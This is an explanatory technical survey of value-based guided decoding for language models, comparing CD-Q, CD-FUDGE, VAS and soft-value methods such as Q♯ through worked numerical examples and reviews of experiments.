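The method closest to CD-Q is implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. Like CD-Q, it learns from existing texts with one-step targets, but its targets approach the value of the best next token in the data rather than the average value under the base model, so training doesn't require probabilities from a separate model.

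### Noise against inherited error

Suppose that after a prefix s the base model is equally likely to write A, from which 80% of rollouts succeed, or B, from which 20% do. The true value of s is 0.5. Three possible targets for it behave very differently, even if the scorer's values for A and B are exact:

| Target for s | Possible values | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of one rollout (CD-FUDGE) | 0 or 1 | 0.25 |
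| Value of the token in the response | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.09 |
| Average over both tokens (CD-Q) | 0.5 | 0 |

The choice between A and B accounts for 0.09 of the variance, because it moves the value 0.3 up or down from 0.5. The remaining 0.16 comes from chance in the rest of the rollout. Using the value of the token in the response as the target removes the 0.16, and averaging over both tokens removes the 0.09 as well.

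However, CD-Q's targets inherit the errors in its later estimates. If the scorer outputs 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B, the target for s is 0.65. More training on s will not bring its value back to 0.5 until those two estimates improve. An average of 11 rollout rewards would typically be off by the same 0.15, but more rollouts would shrink that error. Errors in the later estimates can also cancel in the target. With estimates of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, the target is exactly 0.5, although the estimated gap between A and B is a third too small.

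Researchers disagree about how much the noise matters for text. Bahdanau and colleagues chose one-step targets, arguing that the variance of Monte Carlo targets grows quickly with the number of steps. This is a serious problem when rewards are given at every step and add up, as in many games, but a single final reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, however long the response is. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that avoiding bias matters more than reducing noise, because a reward for the whole response does not accumulate. They also suspect that noise harms regression less than it harms the reinforcement learning updates that train a language model. To prepare a value network, they essentially use CD-FUDGE, training the network to predict the rewards of responses generated by a fixed model.

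There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that one-step targets save much data here. In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo (2023) prove that the saving depends on how often different paths merge. Their example is a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page, all leading to the same checkout page. Monte Carlo learning estimates the sales from each version separately. One-step learning pools the visitors from all 100 versions to estimate how often people buy once they reach the checkout, so it needs only the click rate for each version. In a simulation with five possible states at each of about 120 steps, one-step learning cut the squared error by a factor of about 5 for a state's value and up to 100 for the difference between two states' values.

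Monte Carlo and one-step learning give identical estimates if paths never merge before the end, and prefixes never merge because each one contains its whole history. Suppose ten rollouts start from prefix s. Six continue with A, of which five succeed, and four continue with B, of which one succeeds. The Monte Carlo estimate for s is 6/10. One-step learning from the same counts gives 0.6 × 5/6 + 0.4 × 1/4, which is also 0.6.

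Any saving in data from CD-Q must therefore come from elsewhere. One source is the base model's exact probabilities, which CD-Q uses instead of estimating them from counts. With the correct probability of 0.5 for each token, the estimate in the example is 0.54, closer to the true value of 0.5. The other is the network's ability to treat similar prefixes alike, such as two wordings of the same proof step, which in effect merges their paths. But Cheikhi and Russo point out that pooling buyers at the checkout gives biased estimates if their behavior there depends on which page they came from. Likewise, a scorer that ignores a small difference in wording will be wrong when that difference decides the outcome.

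### How the reward reaches early prefixes

Monte Carlo labels use the reward as the target for every prefix, whereas one-step targets use it only for the complete response. The reward then affects shorter prefixes only through the estimates for longer ones. Suppose the scorer starts at 0 everywhere, the correct value is 1 throughout, and each update moves every estimate all the way to its target. The first update corrects only the complete response, and the second corrects the prefix one token shorter. For a 300-token response, the value of the prompt is still 0 after 300 updates. Almost all the one-step errors are zero during this process, so the loss is low even while the estimates for shorter prefixes are wrong.

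In real training, each update moves an estimate only part of the way to its target, which slows the process. But the network uses the same weights for all prefixes, so a correction near the end can immediately make early estimates more or less accurate.

Multi-step targets mix the scorer's estimates after one token, two tokens and so on with the final reward, in proportions set by a number α between 0 and 1. (Most papers call this number λ, the same letter as the guidance weight.) At α = 0 the target is the one-step estimate, and at α = 1 it is the final reward. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) explain in *Le Critique* that raising α generally reduces bias and increases variance. They use α = 1 in all their experiments on training language models with value functions.

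Yuan and colleagues show that at the common setting of 0.95, the reward has a weight of only 0.95^n in the target for a prefix n tokens before the end. That is 0.6% at 100 tokens and practically zero at 1,000, and the scorer's own estimates make up the rest. The reward can still reach the target indirectly through those estimates over many updates, so the decay mainly delays its influence. But if the scorer starts out badly wrong, a long delay means many updates towards bad targets.

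The experiments of Yuan and colleagues do not settle how much this matters. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, using α = 1 for the value network and a lower α for the language model's updates. It solved 41.9% of the test problems, while a version with one shared α solved 29.4%. But the shared version's scores on those problems exactly match the ones they report for α = 1 throughout. Both versions therefore probably had the same value targets, and the drop probably comes from the language model's updates.

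Nikulkov compares the targets more directly, by adding each one separately when training an ordinary reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The full-reward target raised accuracy on the first halves of responses from 53.4% to 77.9% without lowering accuracy on complete responses. The one-step target reached 82.1%, but only at a strength that lowered accuracy on complete responses by about one percentage point. At a milder strength it reached 67.1%. These results slightly favour full rewards, but Nikulkov's one-step target used only the token in the response, so it was noisier than CD-Q's.

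### Length, helpfulness and the choice between blocks

Mudgal and colleagues tested both scorers on prompts from Reddit conversations. The base model was PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, which was also the starting point for training the scorers. In the first task, the reward was the logarithm of the response's length divided by 1,024 tokens. In the second, the reward came from a model trained on people's judgements of which replies were more helpful and harmless. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, then compared the guided replies with the base model's.

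They used each scorer in two ways. The first was the usual reweighting of every token. In the second, the base model writes K candidate blocks of several tokens each, the program keeps the block with the highest score, and the process repeats from there. The natural comparison for the second method is *best-of-K*, in which the base model writes K complete responses and the program keeps the one with the highest reward.

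| | Length | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Token by token | Both scorers beat the fine-tuned models | Little improvement with either scorer |
| Block by block | CD-Q matches best-of-K; CD-FUDGE does clearly worse | Both improve substantially; neither matches best-of-K |

These comparisons are at equal KL divergence from the base model. The divergences for blockwise decoding and best-of-K are upper bounds, so the true values may be lower. On the length task, CD-Q with 6 candidates per block achieved about the same length and divergence as best-of-K with 50 complete responses.

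The targets thus made a clear difference in only one of the four comparisons. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that noise is the reason, because CD-FUDGE's length predictions for complete responses were much more scattered than CD-Q's. Both methods label a complete response with its actual reward, so the extra scatter presumably comes from noisy labels on earlier prefixes, which affect the predictions for complete responses through the shared weights.

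Noise would also do more harm when choosing blocks than when reweighting tokens. Block selection always takes the highest-scoring block, however small the margin, so it tends to pick blocks whose scores are too high. If two blocks differ in true value by 0.1 and their scores have independent errors of typically 0.05, the better block is chosen 92% of the time, but this falls to 64% with errors of 0.2. Noise affects token reweighting less at moderate guidance weights, because the base model's probabilities still influence which token is chosen.

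On helpfulness and harmlessness, CD-Q's advantage disappeared. The two scorers each matched people's preferences on about 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied their labels. Best-of-K uses that reward model directly, which may be why neither scorer matched its performance. The evidence for CD-Q's target therefore comes mostly from a task whose reward is an exact count. With a learned reward, errors in the reward may outweigh the difference between the targets.

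Both scorers are better suited than FUDGE's classifiers to combining several goals, because the expected value of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their expected values, even if the rewards are correlated. FUDGE multiplies probabilities, which is correct only if the attributes are conditionally independent. When Mudgal and colleagues chose blocks with the helpfulness and harmlessness scorer alone, responses became longer. Adding the length scorer with a negative weight kept responses about as long as the base model's, but made them somewhat less helpful and harmless. Neither scorer needed retraining.

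However, a sum can't express a requirement that the text have both attributes. If each attribute earns a reward of 1, a prefix that always leads to exactly one of them has an expected total of 1, and so does a prefix that leads to both half the time and to neither otherwise. Only the second prefix can produce the text the developer wants.

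## Value Augmented Sampling and the choice of scoring network

Value Augmented Sampling (VAS), the method of Han and colleagues, sits between CD-FUDGE and CD-Q. Its scorer learns partly from actual rewards and partly from its own estimates. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample responses to a set of prompts from the frozen base model.
2. Score each complete response with the reward model.
3. Train a separate network to predict the value of every prefix.
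4. During generation, reweight the base model's next-token probabilities with the network's scores.

Developers can again combine scorers for several rewards, which Han and colleagues propose as a way to adapt one model to different users.

### Mixing targets from one step to the end

VAS trains its scorer with TD(λ), a form of temporal-difference learning that uses the multi-step targets described earlier. The λ in TD(λ) is the mixing parameter α, not the guidance weight.

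Suppose N steps remain in a response, counting the end marker as one. The target for the current prefix gives weight (1 − α)α^(n−1) to the scorer's estimate after n steps and the remaining weight, α^(N−1), to the reward.

For example, take a prefix followed by two more tokens and the end marker. The scorer outputs 0.60 after the first token and 0.30 after the second, and the reward is 1.

| α | Weight on 0.60 | Weight on 0.30 | Weight on the reward | Target |
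|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.897 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A program can compute the targets for a whole response in one pass from the last prefix to the first, since each target is (1 − α) times the next prefix's estimate plus α times the next prefix's target. At α = 0.5, the last unfinished prefix has target 1, the one before it has 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, and the first has 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.625.

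Venkatraman and colleagues write the same target as a correction to the current estimate. If the scorer now outputs 0.50 for the first prefix, the changes between successive estimates are +0.10 and −0.30, and the change from the last estimate to the reward is +0.70. Multiplying these changes by 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and adding the results to 0.50 gives 0.625 again. At α = 1, the changes add up to the gap between 0.50 and the reward, so the intermediate estimates cancel.

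Unlike CD-Q, TD(λ) doesn't need the base model's next-token probabilities, but the base model must have written the text.

The best α depends on how much data there is. In the earlier example, a prefix with true value 0.5 leads equally often to A, with value 0.8, and B, with value 0.2, but the scorer outputs 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B. If those two estimates stay wrong, the mixed targets for the prefix behave as follows:

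| α | Average target | Typical error, 1 rollout | Typical error, mean of 100 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.515 | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.050 |

With one rollout, noise dominates and the scorer's own estimates make the best target. With 100, most of the noise averages out and the inherited error matters more. (In real training the estimates for A and B would improve too, which helps the lower settings.)

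Response length also matters. Venkatraman and colleagues choose α so that the reward keeps about 40% of its weight at the start of a response, which for 8,192 tokens means α ≈ 0.999888. By the same rule, a 300-token response would need about 0.997. On a set of reasoning puzzles, 0.999888 gave significantly better results than 1. They varied α only in the language model's updates, so this isn't direct evidence about value targets, but it suggests that comparing only 0.95 with 1, as several experiments have done, can miss the useful range.

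*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to train the scorer on its own estimates. A network trained to predict the final reward directly can rely on fixed features of the question, such as how hard it looks, whereas temporal-difference training makes it match its predictions from one step to the next. This concern applies to guidance, but the proposed fix is less convincing, because a scorer that outputs 0.5 for every unfinished text also has matching predictions until the last step.

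Han and colleagues' comparison of VAS with "Online FUDGE" tests whether the mixed target helps, because Online FUDGE is VAS with α = 1 and so uses the same training texts with a different target. They also compare VAS with FUDGE, but there the training texts differ as well as the targets, so the effect of the target can't be isolated.

The target is probably not the main limit on performance. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* uses VAS as a baseline for summarizing Reddit posts and reports higher rewards with a scorer trained only on final rewards. That scorer also had the advantages of four responses per prompt and a second round of training on texts from the guided model. The better data evidently made up for any loss from dropping the mixed target.

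### Learning the value of a model that stays fixed

Han and colleagues designed VAS as an alternative to fine-tuning with methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains the language model together with a value network, the critic. Each update to the language model changes how it would finish a given prefix, and therefore the values that the critic should predict. The critic's errors, in turn, push the language model in wrong directions, towards texts on which the critic has had little training. Han and colleagues blame this coupling for the weaker results of reinforcement learning. VAS never changes the base model, so the true value of each prefix stays fixed while the scorer learns it.

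Experiments by Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that the coupling can do lasting damage. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve Sudoku puzzles, using several baselines to judge whether each response did better than expected. One baseline was a critic, another was the average reward of other responses to the same puzzle, and a third started with that average and shifted towards the critic as the critic's predictions improved. The critic alone gave the worst results on Sudoku, yet the third baseline eventually gave the critic more weight on Sudoku than on any other task. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that a critic's early mistakes can hold back training even if the critic becomes useful later.

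Even developers who train both networks together often begin with a fixed language model. *VAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning method for long reasoning, first trains its critic on a fixed model's responses, as Yuan and colleagues did, until measures such as the value loss look good enough. Without this step, the critic starts as a copy of the reward model, which was trained for a different objective, and the language model's responses can become much shorter.

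The case against joint training is weaker than Han and colleagues make it. They report that VAS beats PPO and direct preference optimization (DPO) on standard benchmarks. DPO trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses and has no critic, so unstable joint training can't explain why VAS beats it. Venkatraman and colleagues also found that a jointly trained critic, after only 20 steps of preparation, beat the average-reward baseline on one set of reasoning puzzles.

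Freezing the base model also has a drawback. Han and colleagues describe VAS as solving for the optimal policy, but the expected values do not account for guidance applied after the next token.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* shows the problem with a small example. After prefix P, the base model writes a response with reward 6 half the time and one with reward −6 the other half. After prefix Q, it always writes a response with reward 4. The expected values are 0 for P and 4 for Q, so the scorer favours Q even though the best response begins with P. The paper concludes that values should not depend on the base model, because the base model is what developers want to improve.

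Which prefix is better depends on the guidance weight, so that conclusion is too strong. Suppose the scorer also guides the later choice between 6 and −6. At λ = 1, the guided model almost always picks the response with reward 6, so P is worth about 6 and the expected values rank the prefixes wrongly. At λ = 0.05, the guided model picks that response only 65% of the time, so P is worth about 1.7 and Q is better.

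### One score per candidate, or one for every token

A *per-candidate* scorer reads the prefix with one candidate token added and outputs a single number, so the decoding program has to run it once for each candidate. A *vocabulary-wide* scorer reads only the current prefix and outputs a score for every possible next token in one pass, just as a language model outputs a probability for every token. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, link these to the state-value and action-value functions of reinforcement learning. Both estimate the same quantity, V(sz), but they have different weaknesses.

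The vocabulary-wide form is harder to train because it scores every token in the vocabulary at each position, but the response supplies a label for only one of them. A per-candidate scorer gets no more labels, but it processes the candidate token through all its layers, so it can use what it has learned about that token in other contexts.

Troshin and colleagues add a safeguard against arbitrary scores. Their vocabulary-wide scorer computes

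score of z after s = h(s)·w + h(s)·W e(z).

Here h(s) is the network's internal vector for the prefix, e(z) is a vector for the token, and w and W are learned weights. The first term is a baseline shared by all candidates, so it doesn't affect guidance, and the second is the change that token z makes. During training, Troshin and colleagues pick random tokens from the vocabulary and add a penalty that pushes their second terms towards zero. The scorer therefore leaves the base model's probabilities roughly unchanged when it has learned nothing about the candidates. Removing the penalty made the generated text slightly less fluent.

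The formula also limits which sets of scores the network can represent. The scores form a table with a row for every prefix and a column for every token. If h(s) has d entries, every row is a mixture of the same d patterns, so the table's *rank* (the number of independent patterns it contains) is at most d. Some rewards require a table of higher rank. In an example adapted from Troshin and colleagues, a text mentions one of n people, each with a different first and last name, and earns a reward only if the names match. Each first name has a different correct last name, so the table has rank n. If n is greater than d, no vocabulary-wide scorer of this form can reproduce every score exactly. A per-candidate scorer avoids the limit because its layers process the two names together.

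This limit may rarely matter for broad attributes such as tone. Troshin and colleagues studied the scorer from *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023), a per-candidate method by Deng and Raffel that resembles FUDGE but predicts a graded reward. They trained it to detect toxicity and positive sentiment, then computed its scores for the whole vocabulary after many prefixes. The resulting tables tended to have a rank below the network's width, even though the design allows a higher rank. The training labels were also simple enough for a table of rank below 256 to fit them with a mean squared error of 0.001.

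Troshin and colleagues then trained a vocabulary-wide scorer to imitate the per-candidate one. In detoxification, its trade-off between toxicity and fluency was about the same as its teacher's, and in sentiment control it did slightly better. A version trained directly on the original labels did slightly worse than the imitator. They suggest that imitation helps because the teacher has already averaged out conflicting labels. When the same short prefix appears in both toxic and harmless comments, its original labels conflict, but the teacher's output is a single score.

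Han and colleagues, by contrast, also tried a vocabulary-wide network that separates a baseline from each token's contribution, and found that the per-candidate network performed better. The two results are compatible. A single word often makes a text toxic, and Troshin and colleagues generated at most 20 new tokens in their toxicity test, so a scorer could do well by learning which words to avoid. Judging a candidate token in a longer answer depends more on context. Troshin and colleagues also trained their network to imitate an existing per-candidate scorer, which has to be trained first. For a new and complicated reward, the per-candidate form therefore looks like the safer choice, and imitation can then make scoring faster.

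### Scoring only k candidates

Like FUDGE, VAS scores only the k tokens that the base model ranks highest. It assigns the other tokens the mean of the k scores, so they can still be sampled, whereas FUDGE discards them.

*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* assigns them the value of the current prefix. This has a better justification, because by the martingale property the prefix's value is the average over *all* next tokens, weighted by their base probabilities. The difference can be large. Suppose the program scores two tokens, one with base probability 0.6 and value 0.8, and the other with base probability 0.1 and value 0.2. The remaining tokens have a total probability of 0.3 and an average value of 0.7. The prefix is then worth 0.71, while the mean of the two scores is only 0.5. At λ = 5, VAS's rule cuts the total probability of the unscored tokens from 30% to 10%, while the other rule leaves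 them with 24%. (A cut of this kind may sometimes help, since a base model's least likely tokens include many that would spoil the text.)

Let m be the compute needed to run the base model for one token, and n the same for the scorer. VAS uses m + kn per generated token, compared with m for the base model alone. The table gives the compute per generated token for a base model of 7 billion parameters and k = 20, assuming compute is proportional to the number of parameters.

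| Method | Cost per token of the final response | With m = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | m | 7 |
| Vocabulary-wide scorer, n = 1 | m + n | 8 |
| Per-candidate scorer, n = 1 | m + 20n | 27 |
| Per-candidate scorer, n = 7 | m + 20n | 147 |
| Best of 128 responses | 128m, plus the reward model | 896 |

Han and colleagues report that VAS performs about as well as best-of-128 with less inference compute. The table shows why the reduction can be large and how much of it depends on a small scorer. Using two scorers for two rewards would double the kn term.

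These figures assume the scorer doesn't reprocess the prefix for every candidate. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* avoids this with a *unidirectional* network, in which each token's internal representation depends only on the tokens before it. Adding a candidate leaves the earlier representations unchanged, so the program can store them and process just the new token. For a 300-token response with 20 candidates per step, the scorer processes 6,000 candidate tokens. Reprocessing the response for every candidate would raise this to about 900,000 tokens, not counting the prompt.

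Reusing the base model's internal representations does not avoid the compute needed to score candidate tokens. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* trains a probe, a small network that reads the base model's internal vector at one layer and predicts the reward. The probe itself uses almost no compute, but to compare candidate tokens, the base model would first have to process each one, which takes about km compute. With a 7-billion-parameter base model and k = 20, that is as much compute as a separate scorer of the same size would use.

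Processing the candidates in parallel reduces the waiting time but not the computation, and the delay can still be considerable. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* measured an average of 19.4 seconds per summary with per-candidate scoring and 2.99 seconds with its own vocabulary-wide scorer.

### Small scorers and models behind an API

Since the scorer runs k times per token, a small one saves a lot of computation. Han and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter scorer from Pythia, a family of open models, to guide Meta's Llama-2 7B. The guided responses won 68% of comparisons with the unguided model's. The scorer evidently did not need to be as large as Llama-2 to judge partial responses well enough to improve them.

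Other researchers have had success with small scorers. Troshin and colleagues guided the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 with scorers built on TinyLlama, which has about 1 billion parameters. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* guides a 3-billion-parameter summarizer with a 1-billion-parameter scorer.

These tasks concern summaries, tone and the quality of ordinary replies. Small scorers may do worse on problems where judging a partial answer takes as much skill as finishing it. To value a half-filled Sudoku grid, Venkatraman and colleagues note, a critic must work out whether any valid solution remains, which means solving much of the puzzle. When they gave the critic the solved grid, the language model it was helping to train improved more than on any other task. A scorer used for guidance can't be given the solution, because nobody knows it when the model is writing.

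Han and colleagues also used VAS to guide GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public. VAS needs only sampled responses for training and next-token probabilities for guidance, so it can work through an API that provides both. The API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each step. The experiment used 8,000 queries and tested tool use, where the model has to write correct calls to software tools.

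| | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with VAS |
|---|---|---|
| No worked example in the prompt | 17.4% | 27.9% |
| One worked example in the prompt | 62.8% | 84.5% |

The scorer helped in both cases, but the worked example helped far more. Unguided GPT-3.5 with an example succeeded more than twice as often as guided GPT-3.5 without one. The five-token limit may be part of the reason. Without an example of the tool-call format, the model may not rank the right token among its top five, so the scorer cannot promote it. With an example, the remaining mistakes are more likely to be choices between plausible tokens, which a scorer can correct. Guidance removed 58% of the failures when the prompt included the example and 13% when it did not.

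Guiding a model this way also requires extra requests. When the scorer selects a different token from the one the service generated, the service's continuation no longer applies, so the program has to send a new request with the changed text. A developer who can run the base model locally avoids these requests and can score more than five candidates.

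## Soft values for the KL-regularised objective

Expected values don't account for any guidance after the next token. Zhou and colleagues based their method, Q♯ (read "Q sharp"), on the *soft value*, which includes the effect of later guidance. A scorer can still learn the soft value from the base model's unguided rollouts.

### The best distribution over whole responses

Let p(y) be the base model's probability of a complete response y, and π(y) the guided model's. The objective for one prompt is

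J(π) = (average of r(y) under π) − η × KL(π‖p).

Fine-tuning methods such as PPO usually optimise this objective. Its KL divergence is defined over whole responses, while guidance acts on single tokens, but the two are consistent. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that the per-token divergences, summed over a response, equal the whole-response divergence on average if later tokens are weighted the same as earlier ones.

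The algebra that solved the single-token objective works here too, with responses in place of tokens. The best distribution is

π*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/η) / Z,

and any other π falls short of it by exactly η × KL(π‖π*), as Rohatgi and colleagues show.

A decoder has to draw from π* one token at a time. The probability of token z after prefix s is the share of π* that belongs to responses starting with sz, among those starting with s. Adding up those responses gives

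π*(z|s) = p(z|s) × (average of exp(r/η) over the base model's rollouts from sz) / Z,

with a new Z that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The soft value puts this average back on the scale of the rewards:

V_η(s) = η × log(average of exp(r/η) over the base model's rollouts from s).

The optimal rule is then p(z|s) × exp(V_η(sz)/η) / Z. This is the familiar reweighting rule with λ = 1/η, except that the score is now the soft value V_η.

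### Unrolling the soft Bellman equation

Zhou and colleagues reach the same formula by a route that explains why training doesn't need bootstrapping. In the theory of KL-regularised reinforcement learning, the soft value of a prefix is the highest expected reward, minus η times the KL divergence, that any policy can achieve from there on. It satisfies the *soft Bellman equation*:

V_η(s) = r(s) if s is a complete response,

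V_η(s) = η × log(sum over z of p(z|s) × exp(V_η(sz)/η)) otherwise.

Dividing by η and taking the exponential of both sides removes the logarithm:

exp(V_η(s)/η) = sum over z of p(z|s) × exp(V_η(sz)/η).

The exponentiated soft value is therefore a martingale under the base model. Applying the equation again to each sz gives an average over the next two tokens, and repeating this to the end of the response gives the average of exp(r/η) over complete rollouts. Zhou and colleagues credit earlier papers with this result.

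The value of the best guided policy depends only on how the *unguided* model's rewards are distributed. Labelling a prefix therefore doesn't require simulating the guided policy, and the correct labels stay the same as guidance improves. The derivation works because appending a token always produces the same longer prefix. If a random event followed each token, such as a reply from a user, the equation would average the soft values over that event before taking the exponential, so it would no longer unroll.

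The martingale property also makes the normalizer Z at prefix s equal exp(V_η(s)/η), so the intermediate values cancel over a whole response, as success probabilities do under Bayes' rule.

### A tree on which the two scores disagree

Zhou and colleagues give a small example of a tree whose left branch always leads to a reward of 0.1. From the right branch, the base model earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise.

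| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Soft value, η = 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Soft value, η = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

At η = 0.1, a reward of 1 has weight exp(10), or about 22,026, and a reward of 0 has weight 1. The average weight on the right is 0.05 × 22,026 + 0.95 ≈ 1,102, so its soft value is 0.1 × log(1,102) ≈ 0.70. At η = 1, the two weights are 2.72 and 1, and the left is better again. The ranking changes at about η = 0.73.

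Guidance can achieve a KL-regularised objective of about 0.70 on the right branch. The guided model gets the reward of 1 about 99.9% of the time, at a KL divergence of 2.99, so the objective is 0.999 − 0.1 × 2.99 ≈ 0.70.

Suppose the base model takes each branch half the time. With exact scores and η = 0.1, the two rules give:

| | Chance of going right | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective J |
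|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Expected values | 0.38 | 0.44 | 1.16 | 0.32 |
| Soft values | 0.998 | 0.997 | 3.65 | 0.63 |

The soft values earn more reward but also move further from the base model. Raising the soft rule's η to about 0.26 lowers its divergence to 1.16, which matches that of the expected values, and it still earns 0.53 against their 0.44. Stronger guidance doesn't bring the expected values up to 0.53 either. Their average reward peaks at about 0.47 and then falls towards 0.1 as the rule increasingly chooses the left branch.

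Zhou and colleagues also prove that, as η approaches 0, expected-value guidance has a higher KL divergence than the soft rule if the base model rarely goes left. Their formula appears to include only the first choice, between left and right. Selecting the reward of 1 within the right branch adds log 20, or about 3.0, to the soft rule's divergence. The claim therefore holds only if the base model goes left less than one-twentieth as often as it goes right.

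### Who claimed to solve which objective

Zhou and colleagues criticise both controlled decoding and VAS for not faithfully optimising the KL-regularised objective, which is a little unfair to controlled decoding. Mudgal and colleagues chose a token-level objective, proved that expected values solve it, and remarked that it is more restrictive than the objective for whole responses. They also warned that their evaluation measures divergence over whole responses, which favours competitors such as PPO that optimise it directly.

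A stronger criticism applies to VAS. Han and colleagues pose the problem as maximising the final reward of a whole response under a limit on the KL divergence, and they present reweighting by expected values as the solution. The tree is a counterexample to that claim. Hu and colleagues still give much the same derivation in 2026.

Han and colleagues assume that the base model needs only a small change, in which case their rule is nearly right. When η is large, the soft value is roughly the expected value plus the variance of the reward divided by 2η. On the right branch at η = 1, this gives 0.05 + 0.0475/2 ≈ 0.074, close to the exact 0.08. Expected values are a poor approximation when guidance is strong and some continuations are much better than others, which is also when guidance can help most.

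### Why success probabilities are exact

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of objectives that includes both soft values and FUDGE. In each, every complete response y has a weight φ(y) ≥ 0, and the goal is to sample responses in proportion to p(y) × φ(y). The exact rule multiplies p(z|s) by the average weight of the base model's rollouts from sz.

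With φ = exp(r/η), this is the soft-value rule. If φ is 1 for texts with some attribute and 0 for others, the average weight is the probability that the finished text has the attribute, so multiplying by it, as FUDGE does, conditions on the attribute exactly. Expected values can be exact in the same way for a reward that is never negative, but only if the decoder multiplies by them instead of putting them in an exponent.

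When the reward is either 0 or 1, the soft rule approaches FUDGE's as η falls. If P is the probability of success, the average of exp(r/η) is 1 + P × (exp(1/η) − 1). At η = 0.1 this is about 1 + 22,025P, which is almost proportional to P unless success is extremely unlikely.

In the first section's example, tokens A and B have base probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and success probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. At η = 0.1, the soft rule gives them probabilities of 0.44 and 0.56, the same as Bayes' rule, while the expected-value rule, which puts expected values in the exponent, gives 0.04 and 0.96. The divergence at this token is 0.15 for the soft rule and 1.0 for the expected-value rule. Most of the extra divergence is unnecessary, because later guidance could also have led to a success after A. Lowering η further barely changes the soft rule but moves the expected-value rule closer to always choosing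 B.

### Rare successes dominate the average

Soft values are harder to estimate than expected values. The estimator has to average exp(r/η) over rollouts, where r is a rollout's reward, before taking the logarithm. Averaging the soft values of single rollouts estimates the expected value instead, because each one is η × log(exp(r/η)) = r.

A few high rewards, though, make up nearly all of the average inside the logarithm. On the right branch at η = 0.1, successes occur in 5% of rollouts but contribute 99.9% of the total weight. A sample of ten rollouts contains no success about 60% of the time, which makes the estimated soft value 0. With one success, the estimate is 0.77.

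A network trained by squared error on exp(r/η) has the same problem. Its labels would be 1 and 22,026, so a few successes would dominate the loss. Graded rewards don't help much, since at this temperature raising the reward by 0.5 multiplies the label by about 148. The network would also work for only one value of η.

### Predicting the distribution of rewards

Q♯ trains the network to predict the probability of each possible reward, which avoids exponentiated labels. It applies the exponential only afterwards, when it computes the soft value from these probabilities.

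When the reward is either 0 or 1, the network outputs a success probability P and is trained with FUDGE's cross-entropy loss. The soft value is η × log(1 + P × (exp(1/η) − 1)). For other rewards, Zhou and colleagues suggest a histogram. The range of rewards is divided into bins, the network outputs a probability for each bin, and the loss is −log of the probability it gave to the bin containing the actual reward. The same network can be used with any guidance weight. For example, if the predicted probabilities of rewards 0, 0.5 and 1 are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the soft value is 0.31 at η = 1 and 0.77 at η = 0.1.

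The cross-entropy loss also suits soft values better than squared error does. Suppose the network outputs 0.005 where the true success probability is 0.05, and 0.455 where it is 0.5. Both outputs are 0.045 too low, so squared error penalises them equally, while cross-entropy penalises the first about 17 times as heavily. The first error deserves the heavier penalty because, at η = 0.1, it lowers the soft value by 0.23, while the second lowers it by only 0.01.

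None of this adds information about successes missing from the rollouts, because the network can only pool evidence from similar prefixes. Zhou and colleagues' theoretical guarantee is also weaker when successes are rare. It bounds how far the guided policies fall short of the best J, summed over rounds of training. For rewards of 1 and 0, the bound grows with the average of (1 − P)/P, a ratio that is 19 when the success probability P is 0.05 and 999 when it is 0.001.

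The proof assumes that the network can represent the true reward distribution. Proofs for bootstrapped training typically need a stronger condition, roughly that the network can also represent the target computed from any of its own estimates. When the rewards after a prefix barely vary, the total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, instead of its square root. However, the bound is weak as a practical guarantee because it includes a factor equal to the vocabulary size and another that becomes very large if the base model can generate a prefix from which it almost never recovers.

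### Twist functions for sequential Monte Carlo

Statisticians had a name for this kind of score before it reached language models. *Sequential Monte Carlo* is a sampling method that keeps many partial texts going at once, and a *twist function* ψ(s) tells it which ones are promising. Zhao and colleagues train a network as the twist function. The best twist is the average weight φ of the rollouts from s, up to a constant, so with φ = exp(r/η) its logarithm times η is the soft value. In the simplest version:

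1. The base model adds one token to each of K partial texts.
2. The program gives each text the weight ψ(longer prefix)/ψ(shorter prefix).
3. It draws K texts from the set in proportion to these weights, so it copies good texts and drops poor ones.
4. At the last token, it uses the actual φ instead of ψ.

The last step uses real rewards to correct the learned scores, so the samples approach the target as K grows, even if the twists are poor. Guided decoding with a single response has no such correction.

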